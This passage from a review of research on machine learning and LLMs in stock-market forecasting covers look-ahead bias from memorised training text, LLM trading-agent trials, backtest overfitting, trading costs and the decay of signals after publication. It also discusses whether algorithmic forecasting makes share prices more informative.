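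In the title, beta means how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha means the return left over after allowing for beta and for common styles of investing, such as momentum. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. When Wang hid the companies' names, the models' average returns in 2026 ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%.

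The models fell behind partly because they held a lot of cash. They also moved between shares and cash at the wrong times in the 2020 crash. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

All five models that traded regularly tended to choose companies with good news, but the news did not improve their returns. In repeat runs with two of the models, removing every headline lowered the total return by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

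These results are compatible with the earlier study, which found the weakest effects in large companies. Wang also had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score headlines for tone, much as GPT-4 had done. Its scores had a correlation of 0.021 with the ranking of the next day's returns, compared with 0.005 for a word-counting method. A cost of less than 0.03% per trade would still have erased the profit. The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so the test doesn't show whether the largest models would do better.

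Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested LLM agents at the moments when news moves prices most: before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price falls of at least 3% on bad news. None of the agents did reliably better than buying every time. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash bought after almost all of the falls (96%).

### Recalling the outcome instead of forecasting it

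On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. A researcher who now gives an LLM the original headline and asks for a forecast will probably get the right answer, but the model's training text almost certainly included later articles about the rise.

This is a form of look-ahead bias, and it is harder to remove than a misdated company account because the information is inside the model. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the shares went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

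Some researchers had argued that the problem was minor. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) used ChatGPT's count of good news to forecast the whole American market, and reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for the market. It defended the test on the grounds that GPT-3.5 learned the general meaning of language and was not tuned on future market returns. However, a model can absorb past returns without such tuning, because newspapers print them.

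In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu asked GPT-4o for past stock index levels, share prices and economic statistics. According to CXO Advisory, which summarises investment research, the model accurately recalled figures from before its October 2023 training cutoff, even when told to ignore what happened after a given date.

Recall does not always affect a forecast, so Gao and colleagues devised a test of whether it does. For each company and date they asked Llama, without any headline, whether the share price rose or fell, and allowed the answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is

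*P*(up) + *P*(down)

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The measure is close to 1 when the model commits itself and close to 0 when it does not. They then checked whether forecasts from headlines were more accurate where recall was higher.

On average, a headline score one step higher (good instead of neutral, for example) went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was about 32% stronger where recall was one standard deviation above average. In 2024, after Llama's training cutoff, recall fell almost to zero and the link between recall and the size of the effect was no longer significant. The drop in recall is strong evidence that the recall measure picks up training text. The lack of a significant link in 2024 is weaker evidence, because recall varied too little that year to test it well.

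Later news can get into a test through the LLM, but also when researchers match headlines to prices by calendar date, as many do. A program "trading" at the 4 p.m. close then already has the evening's news. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07%. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) also warns that a naive reading of price moves after news can mislead investors who trade on headlines.

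### How much skill disappears

One remedy is to mask the company's name, so that the model has less to recall. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes an early test by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin in which GPT-3.5's scores produced higher returns with the names removed. The model's general information about a company seems to have harmed its scores more than recall of the outcome improved them. But masking is unreliable, since models in another experiment worked out hidden names and dates from small clues.

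Masking is more informative when a researcher also compares events before and after the training cutoff. In Wang's earnings test, the Gemini agent earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff when it had the company's name, and 0.01% when it did not. After the cutoff, the agent with names lost 0.26%. Wang found no such pattern in three other models, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, clearly recalled some outcomes. Given only a ticker symbol and dates, it correctly identified the direction of the price move for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it.

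A more thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each period, using only text published by then. This is expensive, and the resulting models are small. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions also trained on later text. The survey by Ren and colleagues reports a similar comparison between ChronoGPT-Instruct, another model trained only on text up to a set date, and two models without that restriction.

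| Model | Sharpe ratio with later text | Sharpe ratio without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 3.52 | 3.37 | 4% |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 1.46 | 0.86 | 41% |
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 3.65 | 3.20 | 12% |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1.53 and 1.76 | 0.95 | 38% and 46% |

The ChronoGPT-Instruct figures are best read as upper limits on the bias, because the unrestricted models may also have been better at understanding text. In all four comparisons, more than half of the measured performance remained when the model had not been trained on later text.

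Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, provide further evidence that some of the models' forecasting skill is real. They used models whose knowledge stopped at a fixed date and found that what the models drew from earlier public text was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured.

Trading agents seem to lose more performance after the training cutoff than headline scorers do. *Profit Mirage*, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratios of LLM agents fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. Some of that drop may be due to different market conditions, since the agents traded in different months.

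### Live and forward-looking trials

Trading in real time removes the problem of recall, because nobody has yet written about the outcome. The trials so far have been short, and most of the results are poor. The survey by Ren and colleagues covers several:

- In DeepFund, nine models traded for 24 trading days, during which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. Only one made money.
- In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded real money in cryptocurrency futures over a short season. Most lost money, and the confidence they stated in their trades did not match the results.
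- StockBench, a simulation, uses only months after the models' training cutoffs. Its first version reported that most models did worse than buying and holding the same shares, but a revised version reported that most did better, against a buy-and-hold return of just 0.4%.

In LiveTradeBench, a 50-day trading test, GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 study in which household portfolios managed by AI earned no statistically significant abnormal returns.

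A few weeks of trading can't separate skill from luck. By the approximation used above, an agent whose edge over an index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a valuable edge for most investors, would need 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. To reach it in DeepFund's 24 days, the agent would need a ratio of about 6.5. Even with a full year of data, the alphas in Wang's simulations had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have had to beat its benchmark by more than 14 points to reach the same threshold.

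LLMs also add randomness. Wang found that two runs of the same model on the same days, differing only in a random starting number, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points. A live trial usually runs each model once and can't be repeated on the same days.

The direction of the market also affects how well the models appear to do. In Wang's test on 2022, when the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, all six models lost less than the fund on average because they held so much cash. Someone running a short trial in a falling market could easily mistake the effect of holding cash for skill.

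Longer trials would help, but vendors can update or replace a model during a trial. An agent's track record may then reflect a model it no longer uses.

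## How much profit survives costs, publication and live trading

Most of the evidence that machine learning makes money in the stock market comes from backtests, simulations that apply a strategy to past prices. A researcher can run thousands of backtests and publish the best. The simulation may also ignore trading costs and include stocks of tiny companies that a large fund could hardly buy. In live trading, competitors may find the same pattern and reduce the profit from it. The forecasts' implications for market efficiency depend on how much profit remains after accounting for these problems.

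### False winners

Suppose a researcher tests 100 strategies, none with any forecasting power, and calls a result significant if luck alone would produce it at most 5% of the time. On average, five strategies will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Someone who sees only the best result cannot tell it from a real discovery.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulated such searches on about ten years of artificial daily returns that nothing could predict. The t-statistics below are absolute values, because a researcher can reverse a strategy that reliably loses. A worthless strategy therefore averages about 0.8 rather than zero.

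| Strategies tried | Average t-statistic of the winner | The winner's t-statistic on unseen data | Searches with a "significant" winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

A stricter threshold helps, but after 1,000 attempts the best result, on average, passes even a threshold of three. The number of distinct strategies matters more than the raw count. When Nikolopoulos tried 500 strategies made up of ten groups of near-copies, the best averaged 1.90, the same as the best of ten independent strategies. In machine learning, nobody may know how many distinct strategies were tried, because the program searches through settings and signals. Nikolopoulos proposes running the whole procedure on artificial data with nothing to predict. If the procedure still makes money on the later part of that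 data, it has a fault, such as a leak of future information, though passing the test doesn't prove that a strategy works.

Researchers have searched the same American share data for decades. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2017), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 447 published anomalies, which are signals that seemed to predict returns in ways standard theory could not explain. After limiting the influence of tiny companies, they found that 64% of the anomalies were not significant at the 5% level. When they required a t-statistic of at least three, the figure rose to 85%. But Zhu and Cai cite work by Chen and Zimmermann (2022) that reproduced almost all of 319 published signals, and they attribute the disagreement partly to different definitions, samples and thresholds.

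The choice of inputs can affect a test's results even when the model was not trained on data from the test years. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's 94 company characteristics came from published research, some of it published well after their test period began in 1987, so an investor in 1990 would not have known which characteristics to collect. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) instead gave their models a broad set of signals built from company accounts, without singling out those that later became famous. The strategies still made significant profits on unseen data, but much smaller ones than earlier studies had reported.

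Backtested profits can depend heavily on a researcher's choices. *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (Chang and Lyu, 2026) used small, continually evolving neural networks to rank mid-sized American companies. Trading on the combined rankings of 40 networks earned 27.5% after costs over 2022 to 2024, while trading on the single best network from the same runs earned 4.5%. Chang and Lyu followed good practice by choosing their settings on data from 2016 to 2019, but an earlier study of theirs had already covered the same shares over the test period. Their sample also has survivorship bias. It includes only companies with at least 20 years of history in data that run to the end of 2024, so it leaves out companies that failed or were taken over along the way, which an investor in 2022 could not have known to avoid.

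### The cost of trading

Turnover is the value of the shares a strategy buys and sells in a period, as a percentage of the portfolio. For example, a $100 million portfolio with a monthly turnover of 150% trades $150 million of shares a month. If each trade costs 0.3% of its value, trading costs $450,000 a month, or 0.45% of the portfolio. A monthly return of 1% before costs would then fall to 0.55%. The strategy would break even at a cost of about 0.67% per trade.

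One trading cost is the spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. If those prices are $20.02 and $19.98, each trade costs half the gap, which is two cents a share, or 0.1%. Another is price impact, the amount by which an investor's own order moves the price. Short sellers also pay to borrow shares.

Price impact limits how much money a fund can invest in a strategy. Suppose that the 0.3% cost above consists of 0.1 percentage points of spread and 0.2 points of price impact, and that the impact doubles when the fund grows to $200 million. Each trade then costs 0.5%, the net return falls to 0.25% a month, and the fund earns $500,000 a month, compared with $550,000 when it was half the size.

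Estimates of actual trading costs vary widely. Zhu and Cai cite Frazzini and co-authors (2018), who studied a large private record of institutional trades and found that some common investment styles cost less to trade, and could absorb more money, than several earlier estimates implied.

### Profits from shares that are hard to trade

In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) examined which shares produce the profits of deep-learning models. They used the three-layer network from Gu and colleagues' test to rank American shares from 1987 to 2017, then bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. They repeated this with fewer kinds of shares. The results below, from their *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, are for portfolios with equal amounts invested in each share. The last column gives the alpha, measured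 here against six standard factors such as company size and momentum.

| Shares included | Monthly return | Return after adjusting for six factors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% |
| Without the smallest companies (microcaps) | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% |
| Rated companies, except around a downgrade | 0.67% | −0.03% |

None of these figures includes trading costs. Avramov and colleagues found that these costs would reduce the profits further because the models trade so much, and that profits were much lower outside periods of high market volatility.

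The last row leaves out each company from 12 months before a downgrade to 12 months after it. An investor could not have known a year ahead that a downgrade was coming, so the row shows where the profits came from rather than what a cautious investor would have earned. Most of the profits came from short selling. Among rated companies, the shares that the model ranked lowest returned 0.06% a month, but 1.10% when companies near a downgrade were left out. The model was good at finding companies in trouble, whose shares can be hard and expensive to borrow.

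*Neural Networks and Value at Risk* (2020) quotes an early draft by Avramov and colleagues, in which none of the deep-learning methods had a significant factor-adjusted return when larger companies were given more weight and distressed companies were excluded.

Other results in the appendix are more favourable to machine learning. When Avramov and colleagues excluded microcaps from training as well as testing, the network's adjusted return rose from 0.35% to 0.66% a month, so some of the apparent loss came from the model having learned patterns specific to tiny companies. Without microcaps, the original network still returned more than twice as much as an ordinary regression (1.24% against 0.47%). Simple signals also depended on the excluded shares. The average return from trading on each of the 94 characteristics separately fell from 0.37% to 0.12% a month under the strictest exclusion.

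Later findings differ on how much the models' performance depends on small companies. In *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), leaving out the smallest fifth of shares lowered every model's Sharpe ratio, though an ordinary deep network's fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. *Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models* (2025) reports a model whose Sharpe ratio rose when it traded only larger companies.

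### Models that take costs into account

A model trained only to forecast next month's returns does not account for trading costs. Suppose one signal predicts a gain of 0.5% over the next week and nothing afterwards, while another predicts 0.3% a month for six months. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.6% in total, trading on the first signal loses 0.1% and trading on the second earns 1.2%. The model would still rank the first higher, because its predicted gain over the next month is larger.

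Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) found that models trained without regard to trading costs rely too heavily on short-lived signals in small companies. They trained a model to choose the portfolio directly, with those costs included in the training objective, and obtained higher returns after costs for a given level of risk.

*Attention Factors for Statistical Arbitrage* (Epstein, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result of this kind. Its model compares each share with a portfolio of similar shares and bets on how the gap between them will change. In a single step, the model learns both which shares are similar and when to trade, to maximize the Sharpe ratio after costs. On the 500 largest American companies from 1998 to 2021, its Sharpe ratio was above 4 before costs and 2.3 after, and its net return was 16% a year.

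This is strong evidence against the idea that machine learning works only in tiny companies. But Epstein and colleagues charged 0.05% per trade, plus 0.01% on short positions, regardless of order size. Even that small charge cut the Sharpe ratio by more than two-fifths, and a fund large enough to move prices would pay more. The backtest is therefore of little use for estimating how much money a fund could manage with the strategy.

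### What happens after publication

Even a profitable signal may stop working once other investors know about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals from 80 published studies. For most signals, they measured the return from buying the most attractive fifth of shares and shorting the least attractive fifth. They compared these returns across three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

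The average signal earned 0.582% a month in the years originally studied. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Both declines come from a regression that compares each signal with its own earlier record. The simple averages for the two later periods were 0.402% and 0.264% a month.

The timing of the fall in profit helps separate luck from mispricing. Profit that came from luck should vanish as soon as the data end, whether or not anyone publishes the study, while profit from a pricing mistake should shrink when investors read about it and trade. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as an upper limit on the effect of luck and selective reporting, because some investors probably heard about the research early. On that basis, trading on the published signals caused at least 32 percentage points of the 58% fall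 after publication.

After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers bet more heavily against the shares that the signal ranked lowest. Each newly published signal's returns also became more correlated with those of previously published signals. Profits fell most in shares that were cheap to trade. They fell less in illiquid shares and in shares with large price swings unrelated to the wider market, which are risky to bet on.

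*Zeroing in on the expected returns of anomalies*, a later study of 204 signals, found that profits were close to zero after accounting for trading costs, the fall in profits after publication and the faster trading technology of the early 2000s. It subtracted half the bid-ask spread on every trade, after choosing the best available methods of keeping costs down.

That result applies to the average signal traded alone. A model that combines many signals can reduce trading costs, because buy and sell trades in the same share from different signals cancel out. But machine learning could also shorten the life of a signal by helping competitors use it sooner, as may have happened with the ChatGPT headline strategy. The evidence so far is mixed, since Avramov and colleagues found that deep-learning signals were still profitable in the later years of their data.

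### Funds that trade real money

A fund's actual returns reflect its trading costs, and nobody can change the strategy after seeing the outcome, but few records of such returns are public. Zhu and Cai describe research by Chen and co-authors (2026), who used regulatory filings, labour-market data and strategy descriptions to identify hedge funds that rely on AI. These funds did better than other hedge funds at first, but their lead shrank over time, even among the earliest adopters.

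The decline is consistent with competitors copying a useful technology. The early lead is harder to interpret, because the firms that adopted AI first may also have had better staff or data. A lead is also hard to measure precisely in a small group of funds. Suppose 20 AI funds beat their peers by an average of two percentage points a year for five years, and each fund's lead has an annual volatility of 8%. If the leads are independent, the average has a t-statistic of 2.5. If each pair of funds has a correlation of 0.2, the t-statistic is only 1.1, and the lead could easily be luck.

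Survivorship bias can also inflate hedge funds' average reported returns, because funds usually choose whether to report to commercial databases and many stop when they close. If 80 of 100 funds earn 8% and the other 20 lose 15% and close, the average return is 3.4%, but it appears to be 8% if the closed funds are left out. If AI funds close more often than their peers and their losses are missing, a comparison between the two is biased towards AI funds. A fund may also join a database after a good run and add its past returns, while one that starts badly may never join.

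Secrecy may bias the public record the other way, toward understating profits, because a firm with a very profitable model has good reason not to describe it. Zhu and Cai therefore call the public evidence insufficient rather than negative.

Recording stock picks in advance prevents failures from being left out. Carlin and co-authors (2026), in the study of AI-managed household portfolios that Zhu and Cai review, collected language models' recommendations every day before anyone knew the results. The models favoured large, fast-growing companies with recent share-price gains and media attention. After allowing for these preferences, the researchers found no significant abnormal returns.

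### Efficient prices, payment for risk or costly mispricing

These results leave room for disagreement about how efficient the market is. It may be nearly efficient, and researchers may be finding patterns in old data that investors could not have known at the time. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, showed how this could happen even without selective reporting.

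In their model, a company's dividend growth depends on many characteristics. Investors don't know how much each one matters, so they estimate it from past growth, making the best possible use of the data. They demand no extra return for bearing risk, which removes the joint-hypothesis problem. A share's return is then the error in the investors' forecast.

Suppose a large research budget is equally likely to add two percentage points to a company's growth or subtract two, so investors price in no effect. If the true effect is positive, companies with large research budgets grow faster than expected and their shares do well. A researcher looking back will find that research budgets predicted returns, but anyone who bought the shares at the start was as likely to do badly as to do well.

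Investors would soon learn how much each company characteristic matters if there were only a few, but when there are nearly as many characteristics as companies, they have too little data and their errors remain large. Martin and Nagel proved that if the number of characteristics grows in proportion to the number of companies, the probability that a standard test on the full history finds predictable returns approaches 100%. A portfolio built only from information available at the time still earns nothing on average.

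They then tried to forecast American share returns from each share's previous 120 months of returns. When they ran the regression on all five decades of data, they found well-known patterns, including momentum. When they made each forecast from the preceding 20 years alone, the predictability was much weaker, and in recent years it was "basically nil". They suggest that investors several decades ago could not analyse price histories as well as investors can now.

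The argument applies less directly to tests on unseen data, such as those by Gu and colleagues and by Epstein and colleagues. Martin and Nagel accept that a signal that keeps working on unseen data is much stronger evidence that investors are being paid for taking risk or are making a persistent mistake. Their own test also used only past returns, not company accounts or news.

If the profits were payment for risk, publication should make little difference, because investors would still want the same compensation. Risk alone therefore can't easily explain the 58% fall in McLean and Pontiff's data, though it may account for some of what remained. Avramov and colleagues' results also fit this view poorly. Companies close to a downgrade look risky, so investors should demand higher returns for holding them, yet the model profited from their low returns.

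Mispricing that is costly to remove fits more of the evidence. It explains why profits are largest in small and distressed companies, and why they fall most after publication where trading is cheap. Grossman and Stiglitz's theory implies something similar if trading costs are added to the cost of research. Pricing mistakes in small companies' shares can last for years even when many investors know about them, because a fund big enough to correct them would move prices against itself and lose much of its profit. The case that prices are nearly efficient is stronger for large companies, though Epstein and colleagues' backtest is the main exception.

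## Whether machine forecasting makes prices more informative

When funds compete away the profit from a forecast, their trades push the share price towards what the forecast implied. The price should then reflect the information behind the forecast, making it available to people who never saw the forecast, including company managers. Garriott and Riordan (2020) point out in *Trading on Long-Term Information* that prices that reflect value poorly can lead managers into costly decisions and even slow economic growth.

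Nobody has yet shown whether machine forecasting has improved prices in this sense. The share prices of large American companies have become better guides to their later earnings since the 1960s, but most of the improvement came before 1990. For most other companies, share prices have improved little as guides or have become worse. There is also fairly good evidence that cheap data have led forecasters to put less effort into predicting the distant future. Very little of this research isolates the effect of machine learning. Most of it covers cheaper computing, algorithmic trading and new kinds of data.

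### How economists measure it

Price informativeness is how well today's prices predict companies' future earnings. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, devised a widely used measure. For each year from 1960 they ran a regression across companies:

*E*ₕ / *A* = *a* + *b* × log(*M* / *A*) + *c* × (*E* / *A*) + industry + error

Here *M* is the market value of a company's shares, *A* its total assets, *E* its earnings this year and *E*ₕ its earnings *h* years later. The coefficient *b* measures how much more a highly valued company goes on to earn. Bai and colleagues included current earnings and industry to avoid crediting the market with obvious public information. They defined price informativeness as *b* multiplied by the standard deviation of log(*M* / *A*), which measures how much valuations differ between companies that year.

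Suppose informativeness is 0.04 at a horizon of five years, and two retailers each have $100 million of assets and $10 million of earnings. If the market values one a standard deviation higher than the other, the more highly valued retailer will, on average, earn $4 million more in the fifth year. If informativeness were zero, the difference in their valuations would not help predict their later earnings.

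The measure compares companies with one another in the same year, so it can't detect a pricing error that affects them all equally. If every share were 30% too expensive, *b* and the spread of valuations would stay the same.

### Why prices should improve

Machine learning lowers the cost of research, and in Grossman and Stiglitz's model prices reflect more information when research is cheaper. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, review several tests that support this argument. They define alternative data as relevant information that a company does not disclose itself, such as card payments, social media posts or satellite images of shops' car parks. Researchers found that prices or trading became more informative when companies' filings went digital, when satellite images of car parks became available and when financial bloggers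 wrote more. But the researchers only considered earnings up to about a year ahead.

Prices also respond quickly to news. Most companies announce their earnings outside normal trading hours, when price data are noisy. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, developed a test that handles this noise and found that an announcement almost always makes the company's share price jump. It also makes jumps more likely in other companies' shares and in the market as a whole. An efficient market should produce such jumps, because traders could easily profit from a price that drifted to its new level over several days. The ChatGPT headline study found that some drift remains, mostly in small companies' shares.

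Fast traders seem to help prices adjust. Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan, in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), studied high-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade within fractions of a second. The paper separates the lasting part of price movements from the temporary part, which later reverses. Suppose a large sell order lowers a share's price from $50.00 to $49.90 without any news. The fall is temporary, and a trader who buys at $49.90 helps to undo it. If bad news has instead lowered the share's value to $49.50, a trader who sells at $49.90 moves the price towards its lasting level. On average, the firms traded against temporary movements and in the direction of lasting ones, even on the most volatile days.

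However, their trades predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead. The finding is good evidence that prices reflect information sooner, but not that they reflect more of it. If a program moves a price to $49.50 three seconds before other traders would have, no company manager will make a different decision as a result.

### Fifty years of share prices

Bai and colleagues' main results cover the non-financial companies in the S&P 500. The figures below show their measure of price informativeness, averaged over each decade, in dollars of yearly earnings per $100 of assets.

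| Decade | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 1970s | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1980s | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 1990s | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 2000s | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 2010–2014 | 2.3 | 4.0 | – |

Based on a trend line through the yearly figures, prices in 2010 were about 60% more informative than in 1960 about earnings three years ahead, and 80% more informative about earnings five years ahead. Informativeness rose only slightly for earnings one year ahead. Current earnings already predict next year's earnings well, so prices add less information.

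Prices might have become more informative only because companies now disclose more, in which case the added information would be what managers already knew. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for signs that investors had found out more on their own. Informativeness rose much more for growth companies, whose prospects outsiders can sometimes judge as well as insiders can, and it rose more where professional investors owned a larger share of the company. Prices also became much better at predicting companies' spending on research and development. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests is conclusive, but together the results make it unlikely that disclosure explains the whole rise.

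Machine learning can't explain much of the rise, because most of it came before 1990. The three-year figure was lower in 2010–2014 than in the 2000s, although the estimates are too noisy to establish a real decline. Other changes fit the timing better. Trading became much cheaper, and professional investors' stake in the average company grew from 20% in 1980 to 60% in 2014.

Most companies also did not share in the improvement, and outside the S&P 500 informativeness appeared to fall. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the many young, hard-to-value companies that joined the stock market, especially from the 1980s. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022) divided companies by size and growth instead, and found that size mattered rather than index membership. Informativeness had risen for large, high-growth companies and fallen for large, low-growth companies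 and for small companies of both kinds.

Price informativeness also depends on how fast a company's earnings grow and how volatile they are. Farboodi and colleagues used a model to remove those effects and estimate the share of uncertainty about a company's own earnings that investors' data had resolved. For large, high-growth companies, the estimate rose from 36% in the 1960s to 95% in the 2010s, the highest value the method allowed. For large, low-growth companies, it went from 4% to 3% over the same period. The estimates for small companies are erratic. For small, high-growth companies, they fell from 84% in the 1960s to 8% in the 1970s and were back at 80% in the 2000s, so the size of any one change deserves little weight.

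Farboodi and colleagues' explanation is that data about large companies are worth more. A fund that finds a 2% pricing error can trade far more money on it in a $200 billion company than in a $200 million one, and the research costs about the same. As the biggest companies grew relative to the rest, so did the incentive to study them. According to MIT Sloan, the lack of attention puts small firms at a disadvantage when they raise money to grow. It may also help explain why machine-learning models earned the most from small companies in backtests, since those companies' prices reflect less of the available information.

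### Programs that learn from other people's trades

In May 2026 Foucault told the Atlanta Fed conference that AI could lead to a "misallocation of information production capacity". He meant that a better technology for producing information may not produce the kind that society needs.

He worried that investors who use programs to mine market data free-ride on other investors' research. Orders and trades help predict returns only because some investors have studied the companies and traded on what they learned.

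Suppose a fund spends $1 million to discover that a $40 share is worth $44, and wants to buy a million shares. If nobody notices its buying, it might pay $41 on average and make $3 million before the cost of the research. Now suppose that programs detect the pattern in its buying after the first 100,000 shares, bought at about $40.10, and bid the price up to $43.50. The fund makes $390,000 on those shares and $450,000 on the other 900,000, for a total of $840,000, which is less than it spent on the research. The price approaches $44 sooner, but the fund has little reason to research the next company.

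Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, found evidence that algorithmic trading makes prices less informative before earnings announcements. When investors have researched a company well, its price should move in the right direction before the announcement and leave little adjustment for afterwards. For example, a share's price is more informative if it rises 8% in the weeks before good news and 2% on the news than if it rises 2% and then 8%. Across 54,879 quarterly observations of American shares, prices contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading. The effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

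An experiment by the SEC makes it less likely that the link between algorithmic trading and less informative prices arises only because algorithms trade more in companies that are hard to research. The SEC randomly selected companies whose shares would trade in larger price steps. Algorithmic trading in those shares fell, and their prices became better predictors of the next quarter's earnings.

Garriott and Riordan reached a different conclusion after studying eleven years of Toronto Stock Exchange trading records, ending in 2015. They identified investors who had repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before earnings surprises. These investors' combined profits before large surprises grew almost in a straight line, reaching 3 billion Canadian dollars by 2015, which suggests that programs were not driving them out. Prices were no less informative for shares with more short-term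 trading.

These investors avoided detection by spreading their trades over weeks, timing them for periods when uninformed trading was volatile, and mostly using limit orders, which offer to trade at a set price and wait for someone to accept. Short-term traders often sold to them just before good news. About 80% of the price adjustment came in the week of the earnings report and the week after, and Garriott and Riordan suggest that prices reflect little of the news beforehand because informed investors hide their trading so well. If so, investors still do the research, but managers can't learn from it by looking at the share price.

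The Toronto study is good evidence that skilled investors can still succeed alongside fast trading programs. It is weaker evidence that research as a whole has not declined, because investors who gave up early would lack the long record of success that Garriott and Riordan looked for.

### Fast signals against precise ones

Foucault also described a trade-off, which he had modelled with Jérôme Dugast, between trading fast on imprecise information and trading slowly on precise information. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) starts from the fact that filtering noise out of data takes time. A program can score a headline in a second, while an analyst may need weeks to work out what the news means for the company. When quick signals become cheap, prices are more likely to reflect them before the analyst is ready to trade, so the analysis becomes less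 profitable.

A simplified example shows how prices can end up less accurate when cheap forecasts reduce the profit from careful research. A share trades at $40 and is equally likely to be worth $44 or $36. A researcher who finds out which earns $4 a share. Suppose traders then get a cheap signal that is right three times in four. If the signal points to $44, they bid the price up to $42, the average of the two values at the new odds. The researcher now makes only $2 a share when the signal is right and $6, by betting against it, when it is wrong, so the average profit falls to $3.

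If the research costs $3.50 a share, nobody will do it any more. The price used to take weeks to reach the share's true value. It now moves within seconds but stops $2 away from that value, or $6 away when the signal is wrong. But Dugast and Foucault noted in an earlier version of *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* that a very unreliable signal does less harm. In this example, a signal that is right 55% of the time lowers the researcher's average profit by only four cents.

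The result is theoretical and shows only that cheap signals can make prices less informative. Whether they do depends largely on how much careful research costs. If it cost $2.50 a share in the example, researchers would keep doing it, and prices would adjust faster and end up just as accurate.

### Better forecasts of next year, worse forecasts of year five

Most alternative data describe the present. Images of car parks help predict a retailer's next earnings report, but reveal little about how its strategy will turn out in five years. Dessaint and colleagues studied what happens to long-term forecasts when short-term information becomes easier to get. In their model, an analyst divides effort between learning about a company's existing business and its future growth. Because attention is limited, working on one makes working on the other harder. When data about the existing business improve,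 the analyst may therefore spend less time studying growth.

They tested the idea on forecasts by American stock analysts from 1983 to 2017. For each analyst, day and horizon, they calculated an R², the share of the variation in companies' actual earnings that the analyst's forecasts explained. It averaged 80% for forecasts less than a year ahead, 49% between two and three years ahead, and 31% beyond four years.

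From 1993 to 2017, the R² rose by 11.5 percentage points at horizons under a year, but fell by 11.5 points at horizons beyond three years and by 20 points beyond four. Foucault wrote in Asia Times that the number of companies selling alternative data grew from fewer than 50 to more than 500 over roughly the same period.

Many other things changed in those years, so Dessaint and colleagues also studied the growth of StockTwits, a social network for investors founded in 2008. Its users' ratings of companies helped to predict growth in sales and profits for the current year and the next, but not beyond. Analysts had more of this information if the companies they covered had many followers on the site. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure raised the R² by 0.5 to 0.7 points for forecasts less than a year ahead and lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9 points for those more than two years ahead.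 The shift towards short-term accuracy was larger for analysts who covered many companies, which supports the explanation based on limited attention.

The StockTwits test is good evidence that the data caused the change, although the effect of one site is small compared with the long-run decline. It is less clear whether the result applies to machines. A fund can run a short-term and a long-term model side by side, and Foucault recommends that firms give the two kinds of forecasting to separate teams. But machine learning is better suited to short horizons for a different reason: sixty years of data contain only 12 separate five-year periods to learn from.

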